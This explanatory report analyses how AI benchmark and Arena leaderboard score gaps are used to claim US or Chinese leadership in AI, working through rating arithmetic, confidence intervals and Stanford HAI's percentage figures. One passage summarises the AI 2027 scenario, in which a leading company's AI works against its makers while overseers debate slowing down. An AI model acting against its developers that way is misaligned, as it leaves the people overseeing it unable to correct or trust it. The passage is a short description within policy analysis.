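# Benchmark and leaderboard score gaps as evidence of who leads in AI

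## What a score gap is and what "leading in AI" can mean

A score gap is the difference between two AI models' results on the same measure. Developers, testing bodies and public leaderboards publish these results, and journalists, investors and governments treat the gaps as evidence of who leads in AI and by how much. In spring 2026, two such assessments, both comparing the United States and China, differed widely.

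In April, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published its yearly survey of the field. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reported that the best US model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% and that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". On 1 May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI (2026) put that model about eight months behind frontier models, which are those among the most capable at a given date.

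Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. Stanford HAI took ratings from Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between two anonymous answers, and expressed the difference between the top US and top Chinese ratings as a percentage of the lower one. CAISI ran a set of tests and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. Stanford HAI compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a Chinese model called Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, whereas the strongest US model in CAISI's results was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

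The contrast lasted through the year. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) took its headline phrase from Stanford's summary. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) was still citing the Stanford report in September, and also quoted an expert who called the gap "narrow and fragile". In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record. That cannot be the Arena gap as Stanford HAI calculates it, because that gap was only 0.4% in February 2025. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said Chinese models might lag by up to nine months.

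### Kinds of score and units of a gap

Nearly all published comparisons use one of three kinds of score. The table gives an example of each from spring 2026.

| Kind of score | How it comes about | Unit of a gap | Example | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes between answers | People choose the better of two anonymous answers, and a formula turns the votes into ratings | Rating points | Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview at 1,464: 39 points | Stanford HAI |
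| Tasks solved | A model works through a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule | Percentage points | GPT-5.5 at 78%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44% on PortBench: 34 percentage points | CAISI |
| Combined index | A statistical method turns results on many benchmarks into one number per model | Index points | GPT-5.5 at 1,260, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800: 460 points | CAISI |

PortBench is a non-public test, built by CAISI, in which a model rewrites small programs in another programming language. In its row, the higher score, 78%, is 34 percentage points above the lower score, 44%, which makes it 77% higher in relative terms. Stanford HAI's 2.7% is a percentage of a rating, so it does not mean that the US model solves 2.7% more problems.

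Points on different scales are not interchangeable, although Arena ratings and CAISI's index both borrow the name Elo from chess. A difference in Arena ratings describes the chance of winning a vote, while 200 points on CAISI's index correspond to a threefold increase in the odds of solving a task. An analyst can also use any of these scores to express a gap as a lag in months, which is the time between when the leader passed the follower's current level and when the follower reached it.

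A score also depends on the conditions of the test, which a careful publisher states. CAISI reported DeepSeek V4 Pro's index score as 800 ± 28, a 95% confidence interval, meaning that values from 772 to 828 are compatible with the data at that level. The words "max" and "xhigh" beside model names in CAISI's results are effort settings, which control how much a model may reason before it answers. Higher settings usually raise both the score and the cost. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software projects, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. CAISI says the likely reason is a difference in instructions, in the amount of text a model may process, and in the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, instructions and repeated attempts.

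Such conditions can change scores by more than the gap between two models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluated a later Chinese model, used a short prompt from the developer for the mathematics benchmarks. GLM-5.2 then scored within 1.4 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, so a tester who left it out would have reported a clear US lead in mathematics.

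### Choices to make before looking at any score

Someone who picks the comparison after seeing the numbers can usually find one that supports the conclusion they want. An analyst therefore needs to decide beforehand whom to compare, on which ability, at which date, and which models count.

A score gap can be between single models, developers, countries, or open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. In Stanford HAI's Arena ratings for March 2026, the US led China by 39 points, and closed models led open-weight ones by 49. The best open-weight model, GLM-5, was rated 1,454. China's top-rated model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was closed, so treating "open-weight" as another word for "Chinese" gives the wrong gap. OpenAI trailed Anthropic by 22 points and led Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview by only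 17.

Gaps measured in months need the same care. The research institute Epoch AI, which maintains its own combined index, found that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It also found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The two figures compare different groups of models over different periods, so the difference between them does not show that China has caught up by three months.

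Which model leads can depend on the ability being tested. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on four of nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics (97% against 92% on one of them). Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on the other five, by 17 percentage points on a test of abstract reasoning and 16 on PortBench. The length of a lag can also depend on the ability. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, matched a US model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 in cybersecurity tasks, so it was about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cybersecurity.

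A score gap is close to useless without a date, because the order at the top changes within weeks. Stanford HAI's April publication used a leaderboard from March. By July, CAISI's comparison table listed Claude Opus 4.8, a successor to the model that had topped Stanford HAI's ranking, yet the press was still citing that ranking in September.

Readers most often overlook the last choice, which is whether to count models that the public cannot use. Some models are public and some go only to selected organisations. Others never leave the company that trained them, and these do not appear in score tables like CAISI's. CAISI's May evaluation used only publicly released models to define the frontier. Its July assessment also included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April. On ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on browser software, GLM-5.2 scored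 21.4%, the best public US model 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. The gap is 19 percentage points if only public models count and 36 if restricted ones do. Even the public US models were not tested as ordinary customers get them, because CAISI switched off their system-level safeguards for these capability tests.

### Three claims of rising strength

Once these choices are fixed, a score gap may support one of three statements:

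1. Model A scores above model B.
2. Model A is ahead of model B by a stated amount.
3. The developer or country behind model A leads in AI.

Each statement needs more evidence than the one before, and much of the confusion in public debate comes from people making a stronger statement than the one they have proved.

A claim that one model scores above another needs only results from the same test, under comparable conditions, that differ by more than chance would produce. Some rankings don't meet even this standard. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's index and GPT-5.4 mini, a small US model, scored 749 ± 46, but their confidence intervals overlap, and CAISI describes the scores as similar.

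To say how far ahead a model is, a writer also needs a unit that readers understand the same way and tests that represent the ability in question. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as US models that were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, which included non-public tests, it matched a US model that was eight months old. Both results put V4 Pro behind the newest US model, but the second lag is four times as long as the first. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing results, which is a reason to give its figure more weight, though a different set of tests would have produced a different figure.

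Saying that a country leads in AI is a broader claim than saying that one model beats another. It has to hold across the abilities that matter and all the models that count, and the available measures conflict even on the basic order. Stanford HAI reports that US and Chinese models have traded places at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025, but on Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* proposes settling the matter by an event named in advance, in which a Chinese laboratory reaches first place on a major leaderboard and holds it long enough to change how the market sees the race. That is easy to check, but it tests public perception as much as capability.

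"Leading in AI" may also refer to something other than model scores. Rogelberg lists several of Stanford's other indicators, and the US leads on some while China leads on others. US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 against China's $12.4 billion, and the US had 50 top models to China's 30. China had 20.6% of citations to AI publications in 2024 against 12.6% for the US, and nearly nine times as many industrial robot installations. Leading could also mean having lower prices. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

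Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, divides leadership into four fronts: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and a country's political stability during the economic change. Anthropic ranks intelligence first but concedes that faster adoption could outweigh a deficit in intelligence. It puts US models "at least several months ahead". Anthropic sells such models and argues in the same paper for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has a stake in how large and how fragile people believe the gap to be.

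### Who needs the answer

A company choosing a model often needs only the weakest of these statements, provided the test resembles its own work and the price is acceptable. Governments need to know the size of the lead, usually in months. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described US policy in July as at a crossroads because of Chinese advances, and a decision on export controls depends on whether the lead it would protect is weeks or a year. In its paper, Anthropic asks for policies that would secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

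Scenarios of AI's future also have to assume a size for the lead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) imagines a US company whose competitors are three to nine months behind it. China's leading company trails by about six months in mid-2026 and by two months in August 2027, after stealing one of the US company's models. The lead over China matters to the plot because it is roughly the time available for slowing down and investigating when signs appear that the US company's AI is working against its makers. A committee has to vote on whether to use that time.

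The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later defended this margin mainly on hardware grounds, not on benchmark scores alone. It reasoned that a centralised Chinese effort would have about 10% of the world's AI computing power and the leading US project 15–20%, which suggested a modest US lead of three to six months.

The assumption of a single dominant company has held up less well. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that OpenAI had seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024, but that he now thinks a close race is more likely. He added that close competition would probably shrink the gap between the models companies use internally and those they release. In *AI 2027*, that gap is often at least a few months, as long as some of the leads that people try to infer from public scores.

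## How to read a rating difference on the Arena leaderboard

An Arena rating has meaning only in comparison with other ratings. Readers can convert the difference between two ratings, such as the 39-point US lead in Stanford HAI's report, into the share of votes one model would win against the other.

### From a vote to a rating

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Arena site collects votes. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for one of the two answers, a tie or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because so many different people would not share one grading standard. The site had about 240,000 votes at the time of the paper. By 22 November 2026, its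 main text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026).

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, converts all these votes into one number per model. It gives each model a strength and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths. A computer then finds the strengths under which the recorded votes would have been most likely. If A usually beats C and C usually beats B, the calculation places A above B even when the two have never met. Arena finally stretches the strengths onto a chess-like scale, on which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. A model rated d points above another therefore has an expected win rate of

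1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Claude Opus 4.6 is 39 points ahead of Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, so d/400 is 0.0975, 10^(−0.0975) is 0.799, and Claude would win 1/1.799, or 55.6%, of votes between the two. A gap of 5 points gives 50.7%, and a gap of 174 points gives 73.1%. Weak models win some votes even when the gap is very large. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model from IBM, was 222 points behind the leader in November and would still win about 22% of votes against it.

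The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, since adding 100 points to every rating wouldn't change any predicted vote. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena fixed the scale by giving one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, a rating of 1,114. A gap given as a percentage of a rating, like Stanford HAI's 2.7%, depends on that choice.

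Ties also affect the size of a gap. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, so the 55.6% win rate for a 39-point gap includes half of the ties. If 30% of votes between two models were ties, the higher-rated model would win 40.6% of the votes and lose 29.4%. Without the ties, it would win 58%, which corresponds to a 56-point gap. In mid-November, first and tenth place were 29 points apart on Arena's standard leaderboard and 36 points apart on its version without ties. Dropping the ties removed about a quarter of the leading models' votes and widened the leader's confidence interval from ±10 to ±13. Because the gaps and the uncertainty both grew, the models were about as hard to separate as before.

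### Style control and other corrections

The 2024 method counted votes without adjusting for the style of the answers. However, people tend to prefer longer answers, and answers with headings, lists and bold type, partly regardless of content. Arena has since added a correction called style control, which adds terms to the Bradley-Terry calculation for the differences in length and formatting between the two answers. These terms account for the part of the votes that correlates with style, so the resulting model strengths estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

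Adjusting for answer length can remove some of a strong model's real advantage, because the model may write longer answers when it has more useful things to say. The effect of style also differs between tasks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the company noticed a different effect on its search leaderboard and returned to the plain Bradley-Terry model there while it studied this. When comparing two Arena tables, it helps to check that both use the same style setting.

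Several other changes affect comparisons over time:

- In July 2025 Arena strengthened its limit on how often the most repeated prompts count, which removes around 10% of votes. It also strengthened a filter for conversations in which the visitor tries to find out a model's name, which make up less than 4% of votes.
- In September 2025 it began to remove votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal.
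- In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site had turned into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the developer whose model had produced the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrects for both with extra terms, as it does for style.

The chats added in May have longer and harder prompts, and every counted vote in them is a win for one model. Ties pull rating differences towards zero, so adding these chats should widen the differences slightly even if no model changes. A gap from March 2026 is therefore not quite comparable with one from November 2026.

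### How many votes a difference needs

Every Arena rating comes with a confidence interval. Until July 2025, Arena calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the recorded votes at random and measuring how much the resulting ratings vary. Arena then switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation. In the same change, it gave more weight to rare pairings so that models with many votes would not dominate the result, which made the intervals wider. The intervals account only for random variation in which votes were cast, not for the possibility that Arena's visitors or their prompts are unrepresentative.

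The simplest way to see how much evidence a gap needs is to imagine that two models meet only each other and that nobody votes for a tie. If p is the expected win rate, the 95% interval around it just excludes an even split after

1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)² votes.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | about 18,500 |
| 7 points | 51.0% | about 9,500 |
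| 15 points | 52.2% | about 2,100 |
| 39 points | 55.6% | about 300 |
| 174 points | 73.1% | about 14 |

Halving a gap roughly quadruples the votes required. Even with exactly the required number of votes, a real gap of the stated size would still go undetected about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about twice as many votes. In practice, the ratings also draw on votes against other opponents, and Arena shows similar models together more often because those pairs are the most uncertain.

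Ranks are unstable when models' intervals overlap, so Arena reports two kinds of rank. The raw rank, which news reports nearly always give, is a model's place in the list. The rank spread is the range from the best to the worst place the model could hold, given all the models' intervals. In mid-November, Arena's leader had a spread of 1 to 3, the third-placed model 1 to 8, and the ninth-placed model 4 to 20.

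Overlap is a strict test, though, that misses some real differences. To compare just two models, an analyst should calculate the interval for the difference between their ratings. If the errors are independent, which is roughly true here, the margin of that interval is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For example, two models at 1527 ± 10 and 1512 ± 6 have overlapping intervals, but their difference is 15 ± 12, which excludes zero.

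### What happens when a few votes disappear

Huang and colleagues tested the ranks in another way, by asking how few votes someone would have to delete to change the model at the top. They estimated each vote's influence on the difference between two ratings, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings exactly.

In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting just two (0.003%) moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. The second-placed version had lost both votes to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such losses are very unlikely under the Bradley-Terry model, so each one lowers the rating more than an ordinary loss does. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

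Other rankings were less sensitive to deleted votes. To change the top model, Huang and colleagues had to delete 18 of 10,501 votes on Arena's web development leaderboard and 92 of 3,355 on MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. The basketball result was closer to Arena's, as deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team.

The study shows that the two leading models were practically tied, so almost any small change in the votes could reverse their order. It does not show that ordinary random error would do so as easily, because chance is very unlikely to remove exactly the two votes that matter most. Removing two votes would not reverse a 39-point gap. Deliberate interference is a more practical worry. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could significantly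 change the top ranks. Arena's filter for abnormal voters addresses this kind of attack.

### The standings in late November 2026

The table shows the text leaderboard that the Chinese technology site IT之家 published in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for the week to 29 November. The table also includes the highest-rated Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which ranked 22nd.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Rating | Interval | Votes |
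|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ± 10 | 1517–1537 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ± 5 | 1515–1525 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1512 ± 8 | 1504–1520 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1512 ± 6 | 1506–1518 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 1501–1513 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1504 ± 4 | 1500–1508 | 45,277 |
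| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 3 | 1500–1506 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1502 ± 8 | 1494–1510 | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1502 ± 5 | 1497–1507 | 22,920 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1501 ± 4 | 1497–1505 | 64,030 |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 1488 ± 4 | 1484–1492 | 45,111 |

Carbon leads Argon by 7 ± 11 points, so Argon could be ahead, and first place is unsettled. Carbon's interval has remained wide because its vote count has stayed around 4,260 since mid-November. Both models are distinguishable from Claude Opus 5.5 and everything below it, because their intervals lie entirely above those models' intervals. Carbon's 15-point lead over Neon and Muse Wonder narrowly passes the test for differences, but Argon's 8-point lead over the same two is at or below the smallest difference the data can detect. The six models in fifth to tenth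 place, all from Anthropic, span only 6 points, so ranking them against each other is not justified.

Google has the top-rated text model. Its lead over Anthropic's best is about 20 points, or a win rate of 53%. Its lead over Kimi K3 is 39 ± 11 points, or a win rate between 54% and 57%. This happens to match the US lead that Stanford HAI found in March between two different models.

### Why ratings move

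The top-ranked model changed twice within about a month in autumn 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on 27 September with 1,509 points, Argon four days later with 1,525, and Carbon on 29 October with 1,528, according to *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026). All three ratings had fallen slightly by the end of November. Neon fell faster, from 1,518 on Arena's table of 18 November to 1,513 in the figures IT之家 published on 23 November.

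A model can fall many places on the leaderboard when its rating drops only slightly. Qwen3.8-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, entered in fifth place with 1496 points in the table IT之家 published on 3 August. Five weeks later IT之家 listed it 22nd with 1480, and on 30 November it was 26th with 1484. A 16-point drop lowers the expected win rate against a similarly rated model by only about two percentage points. Qwen fell 17 places because many models had close ratings and new ones had entered above it.

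Chance explains some of these declines. A new model has few votes and a wide interval, and the press notices the models whose early votes happened to be good. Their ratings tend to fall as more votes arrive. Arena marks some new scores as preliminary because the developer tested the model anonymously on the site before release, and the rating may shift once the public brings its own prompts. Some developers test several unreleased variants and publish only the best, which raises their scores further.

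A model's rating also depends on which opponents it faces. The Bradley-Terry model uses one number to describe a model's strength against every opponent, but a model may do unusually well against weak models and unusually badly against a particular strong one. When new models enter, the mix of comparisons changes, and such a model's rating moves even if its answers stay the same. A change in the prompts also moves the rating of a model that is better at some subjects than at others.

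Voters might also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Individual voters also chose "both are bad" more often over time, so a change in who visited the site cannot explain all of the rise. But the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend in 2024.

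That result supports using Arena to compare models and counts against reading its scores as absolute grades. People became harder to satisfy but didn't change their minds about which model was better. The additional "both are bad" votes could still narrow rating gaps slightly, because they replaced votes that named a winner and the rating calculation may count them as ties. If it does, and the stronger model in a pair wins 60% of decisive votes, the gap would shrink from 59 to 54 points when "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3%, the increase Chen and colleagues found in the pairs with the most data.

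### What the votes measure

Arena's text leaderboard displays the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", which accurately describes what the votes measure. Each vote records which answer a visitor preferred on a prompt they chose, usually in a short conversation. A wrong answer can win if the visitor doesn't notice the mistake.

Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of votes by having Berkeley graduate students judge a sample of 160 comparisons, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up the facts. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of this difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They also expected the users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and noted that the votes concern helpfulness, not safety. In their data, 77% of conversations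 were in English and 5% in Chinese, which matters when comparing American and Chinese developers.

The leader varies by task. On 30 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the web development leaderboard, where people compare working web pages, with 1822 ± 15. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1820 ± 11, and Google's Carbon was fourth, about 50 points behind. Fable 5.2 was eighth in the text ranking. OpenAI had no model in the top 15 for text but four of the top ten for web development. The best US model led the best Chinese one by 70 points in web development, which corresponds to a 60% win rate, and by 39 points in text.

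Fable 5.2 also led Arena's ranking of agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with tools. Arena introduced this ranking in June 2026. It relies mainly on user behaviour, such as whether people download the resulting files or have to correct the model, and reports a percentage instead of a rating. Fable 5.2 scored 27.4% ± 3 and second-placed Opus 5.5 scored 19.1% ± 2, a much clearer lead than any in the text ranking. Someone who cites "the Arena leader" without naming the leaderboard could mean Google or Anthropic.

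### Whether easy prompts shrink the gaps

Many visitors ask for things that every good model can do. When two answers are equally good, the votes split about evenly, which narrows the rating gap between the models. Suppose two models are equally good on 70% of prompts, and the stronger one wins 70% of votes on the remaining, harder prompts. Its overall win rate is 56%, which corresponds to a gap of 42 rating points. On the harder prompts alone, the gap would be 147 points.

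Chiang and colleagues found in 2024 that the gap between two models varied widely by topic. They took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers of an earlier GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on programming games in Python, 73.3% on database queries and 53.3% on film recommendations. In rating points, that is a gap of nearly 600 on the Python games and 23 on film recommendations. The samples were small and the judge was an AI model, but the range is far too wide to be chance. Chiang and colleagues also built a separate test from difficult prompts that visitors had submitted, and it showed a larger gap between closed and open-weight models than MT-bench did.

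Inattentive voting also narrows gaps. In the comparisons that the Berkeley students rechecked, Arena users preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama 2 13B 81% of the time, while the two students preferred it 87% and 89% of the time. These rates correspond to a rating gap of about 250 points for the users and 330 to 370 points for the students.

The evidence from current models is more mixed. The top ten models span 77 points in the web development ranking, three times as many as in the text ranking, which fits the idea that demanding tasks separate strong models better. But Carbon led the next model by seven points overall and by only one point in Arena's text category for software and IT services, which holds about a third of all votes. Selecting difficult prompts will not create a gap between two models that are nearly equal on them.

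Arena responded to this problem in November 2025 by introducing a leaderboard based on the 5.5% of prompts that demand the most expertise, and reported that these prompts separated models more sharply. So the argument is probably right that an overall Arena gap understates how far apart two models are on hard work. But it gives no general factor for enlarging the gap, because the right factor depends on the two models and the task; multiplying every gap by three, for example, would be wrong for software services.

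### The case for using Arena

Despite these limits, Arena has two advantages over fixed tests. A developer cannot raise a model's score simply by training it on the answers, as it could with a published test, because Arena has no answer key to leak and its visitors keep bringing new prompts. Some prompts do recur, which is why Arena limits repeated ones. Because people judge the responses, Arena can also compare models on tasks that have no single correct answer, such as rewriting a difficult letter or explaining a diagnosis.

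Users' requests vary widely. Chiang and colleagues sorted the early prompts into 600 topics, and the largest contained only 1% of them. Voters do not know which model wrote which answer, so a company's reputation cannot directly influence them. Ratings also have no upper limit, whereas a test becomes useless for comparing models that all score near 100%.

A 56% win rate on ordinary requests is close to what a company needs to know when choosing a chat assistant for the general public. The sample should include easy prompts because the company's customers will send them too. A government that wants to know which country's models are better at cyberattacks or scientific research learns little from the same number, because few of the votes concern such work and most voters could not check the answers.

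## How Stanford's AI Index calculates its gap figures

Stanford HAI calculated both its US–China gap and its gap between closed and open-weight models by dividing the difference between two Arena ratings by one of them. *Technical Performance* (2026), the AI Index chapter with both gaps, uses Arena's historical text leaderboard as of March 2026, with style control on. The table gives the chapter's main results and adds the expected win rate for each gap.

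| Comparison | Date | Gap in rating points | Published percentage | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US over China | February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 50.7% |
| US over China | March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 55.6% |
| Closed over open-weight | May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73.1% |
| Closed over open-weight | August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51.0% |
| Closed over open-weight | March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57.0% |

The percentages can be reproduced by dividing the difference between two ratings by the lower one. For the US and China, the ratings were 1,503 and 1,464, and 39 divided by 1,464 is 2.7%. For closed and open-weight models, they were 1,503 and 1,454, and 49 divided by 1,454 is 3.4%. The list of highlights at the front of the chapter gives 3.3% instead, which is 49 divided by the higher rating, 1,503. The two headline figures, 2.7% and 3.3%, therefore have different denominators, though this changes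 the result by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Stanford HAI describes two similar gaps in very different terms. It calls the 39-point gap between the US and China "effectively closed", but says the 49-point gap between closed and open-weight models "reopened". Both gaps had earlier been close to zero, at 5 points and 7 points respectively. If the gap between closed and open-weight models reopened, then the US-China gap also did by the same standard.

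### Why the percentage has no fixed meaning

A percentage of an Arena rating doesn't make sense because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A rating of zero doesn't mean a model has no ability, whereas zero kilograms does mean no weight. Arena adds 1,000 to every model's calculated strength and calls this step purely cosmetic, but adding a different number would change Stanford HAI's percentages.

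| Change to every rating | US and Chinese ratings | US–China gap | Closed–open gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,503 and 1,464 | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 and 464 | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| Subtract 1,400 | 103 and 64 | 61% | 91% |
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 and 2,464 | 1.6% | 2.0% |

All four rows describe the same votes, and in each the US model leads by 39 points and would win 55.6% of comparisons. The percentage gap between two temperatures also depends on the scale. A temperature of 20°C is 100% higher than 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a gap of only 36%.

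The percentage also shrinks as ratings rise, even if the gap in points stays the same. The top rating was 1,322 in early 2023 and 1,503 in March 2026. A model 100 points behind the leader would have trailed by 8.2% at the first date and 7.1% at the second, although the leader would have won 64% of votes both times.

Stanford HAI adds that the US–China gap stayed "in the single digits" over the past year. This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because with the leader at 1,503, any model above about 1,366 is less than 10% behind, even though the leader could win up to 69% of votes against it. Of the eight developers in Stanford HAI's chart, only Meta was more than 10% behind.

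### What the 39 points do support

Random variation in the votes is unlikely to explain a 39-point gap. Stanford HAI notes that many of the top models' confidence intervals overlap, but even with a margin of ±10 on both ratings, the difference would be 39 ± 14. The gap is evidence that in March 2026 Arena's visitors preferred the best US model's answers to the best Chinese model's by a small but measurable margin.

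*美國 AI 投資逾 2859 億美元遙遙領先 中國模型表現差距卻不到 3%* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, points out that this figure is the gap between two particular models, so it does not establish that US and Chinese models perform equally well in general. The article also leaves open which country leads in robotics, chips, scientific discovery, deployment, safety or military systems.

### The gap between the top four developers

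Stanford HAI also reports that fewer than 25 points separated the top four developers in March 2026, compared with roughly 97 a year earlier. The best models from Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481) spanned 22 points, so Anthropic's would win 53% of votes against OpenAI's. The earlier figure comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), in which Google led with 1,385 and xAI was fourth with 1,288. With that gap, Google's model would win 64% of votes against xAI's.

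Most of this change came from the fourth-place score. In early 2025, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek were within 23 points of each other, and xAI was another 74 points below DeepSeek. Among the top three alone, the spread fell only from 23 points to 9. All four leading developers in 2026 were American, whereas China's DeepSeek had been third the year before. The convergence of the 2026 leaders is evidence of closer competition within the US, but it doesn't show how Chinese developers compare.

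### How two measures became one trend

In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI compared the US and China using Arena ratings and also by subtracting one country's best score from the other's on each of four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | US lead, end of 2023 | US lead, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 17.5 percentage points | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Expert-level questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
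| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 31.6 | 3.7 |

These scores have a real zero, because a model that solves none of the tasks scores zero. A lead of 17.5 points on MMLU means the best US model correctly answered 17 or 18 more questions in every hundred. Stanford HAI reported the Arena gap separately in the 2025 edition, and it fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI compared the two countries' models on Arena alone.

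The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) combined the two measures, reporting that the gap had collapsed to 2.7%, "down from 17.5-31.6 percentage points in May 2023". The 2.7% is a percentage of a rating, while the earlier figures are shares of test questions, so together they don't show a trend. The benchmark figures also date from the end of 2023, not May, and the range omits the 13.5-point gap on MMMU.

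The article describes the US lead in model performance as "less than three percentage points", which treats the rating as a share of tasks solved. It ends by calling the gap "2.7% and shrinking". According to the 2026 edition's figures, the gap had grown from 5 rating points to 39 over the previous 13 months.

A correct account reports the Arena and benchmark figures separately. On Arena, the US lead fell from more than 300 rating points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026. On the four benchmarks, the lead was 13.5 to 31.6 percentage points at the end of 2023 and 0.3 to 8.1 a year later. Rogelberg avoided the error of combining the two sets by giving only the Arena figures.

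Other organisations publish percentages that look like part of Stanford's series. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, gives figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group. Bloomberg's gap averaged 10–15% over the previous 12 months, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. These figures probably rest on LiveBench, which the article mentions and which is a benchmark that is regularly updated with new questions. Someone who placed them after Stanford's 2.7% for March would conclude that the US lead had more than tripled by May and then begun to shrink. The gap of around 3% that China Daily called the lowest on record in October would fit Bloomberg's series better than Stanford's.

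### Checking claims against the report's own numbers

Several statements in the 2026 chapter, and in summaries of it, do not match the ratings printed beside them. Readers can find these errors by subtracting the ratings or counting the names on a chart.

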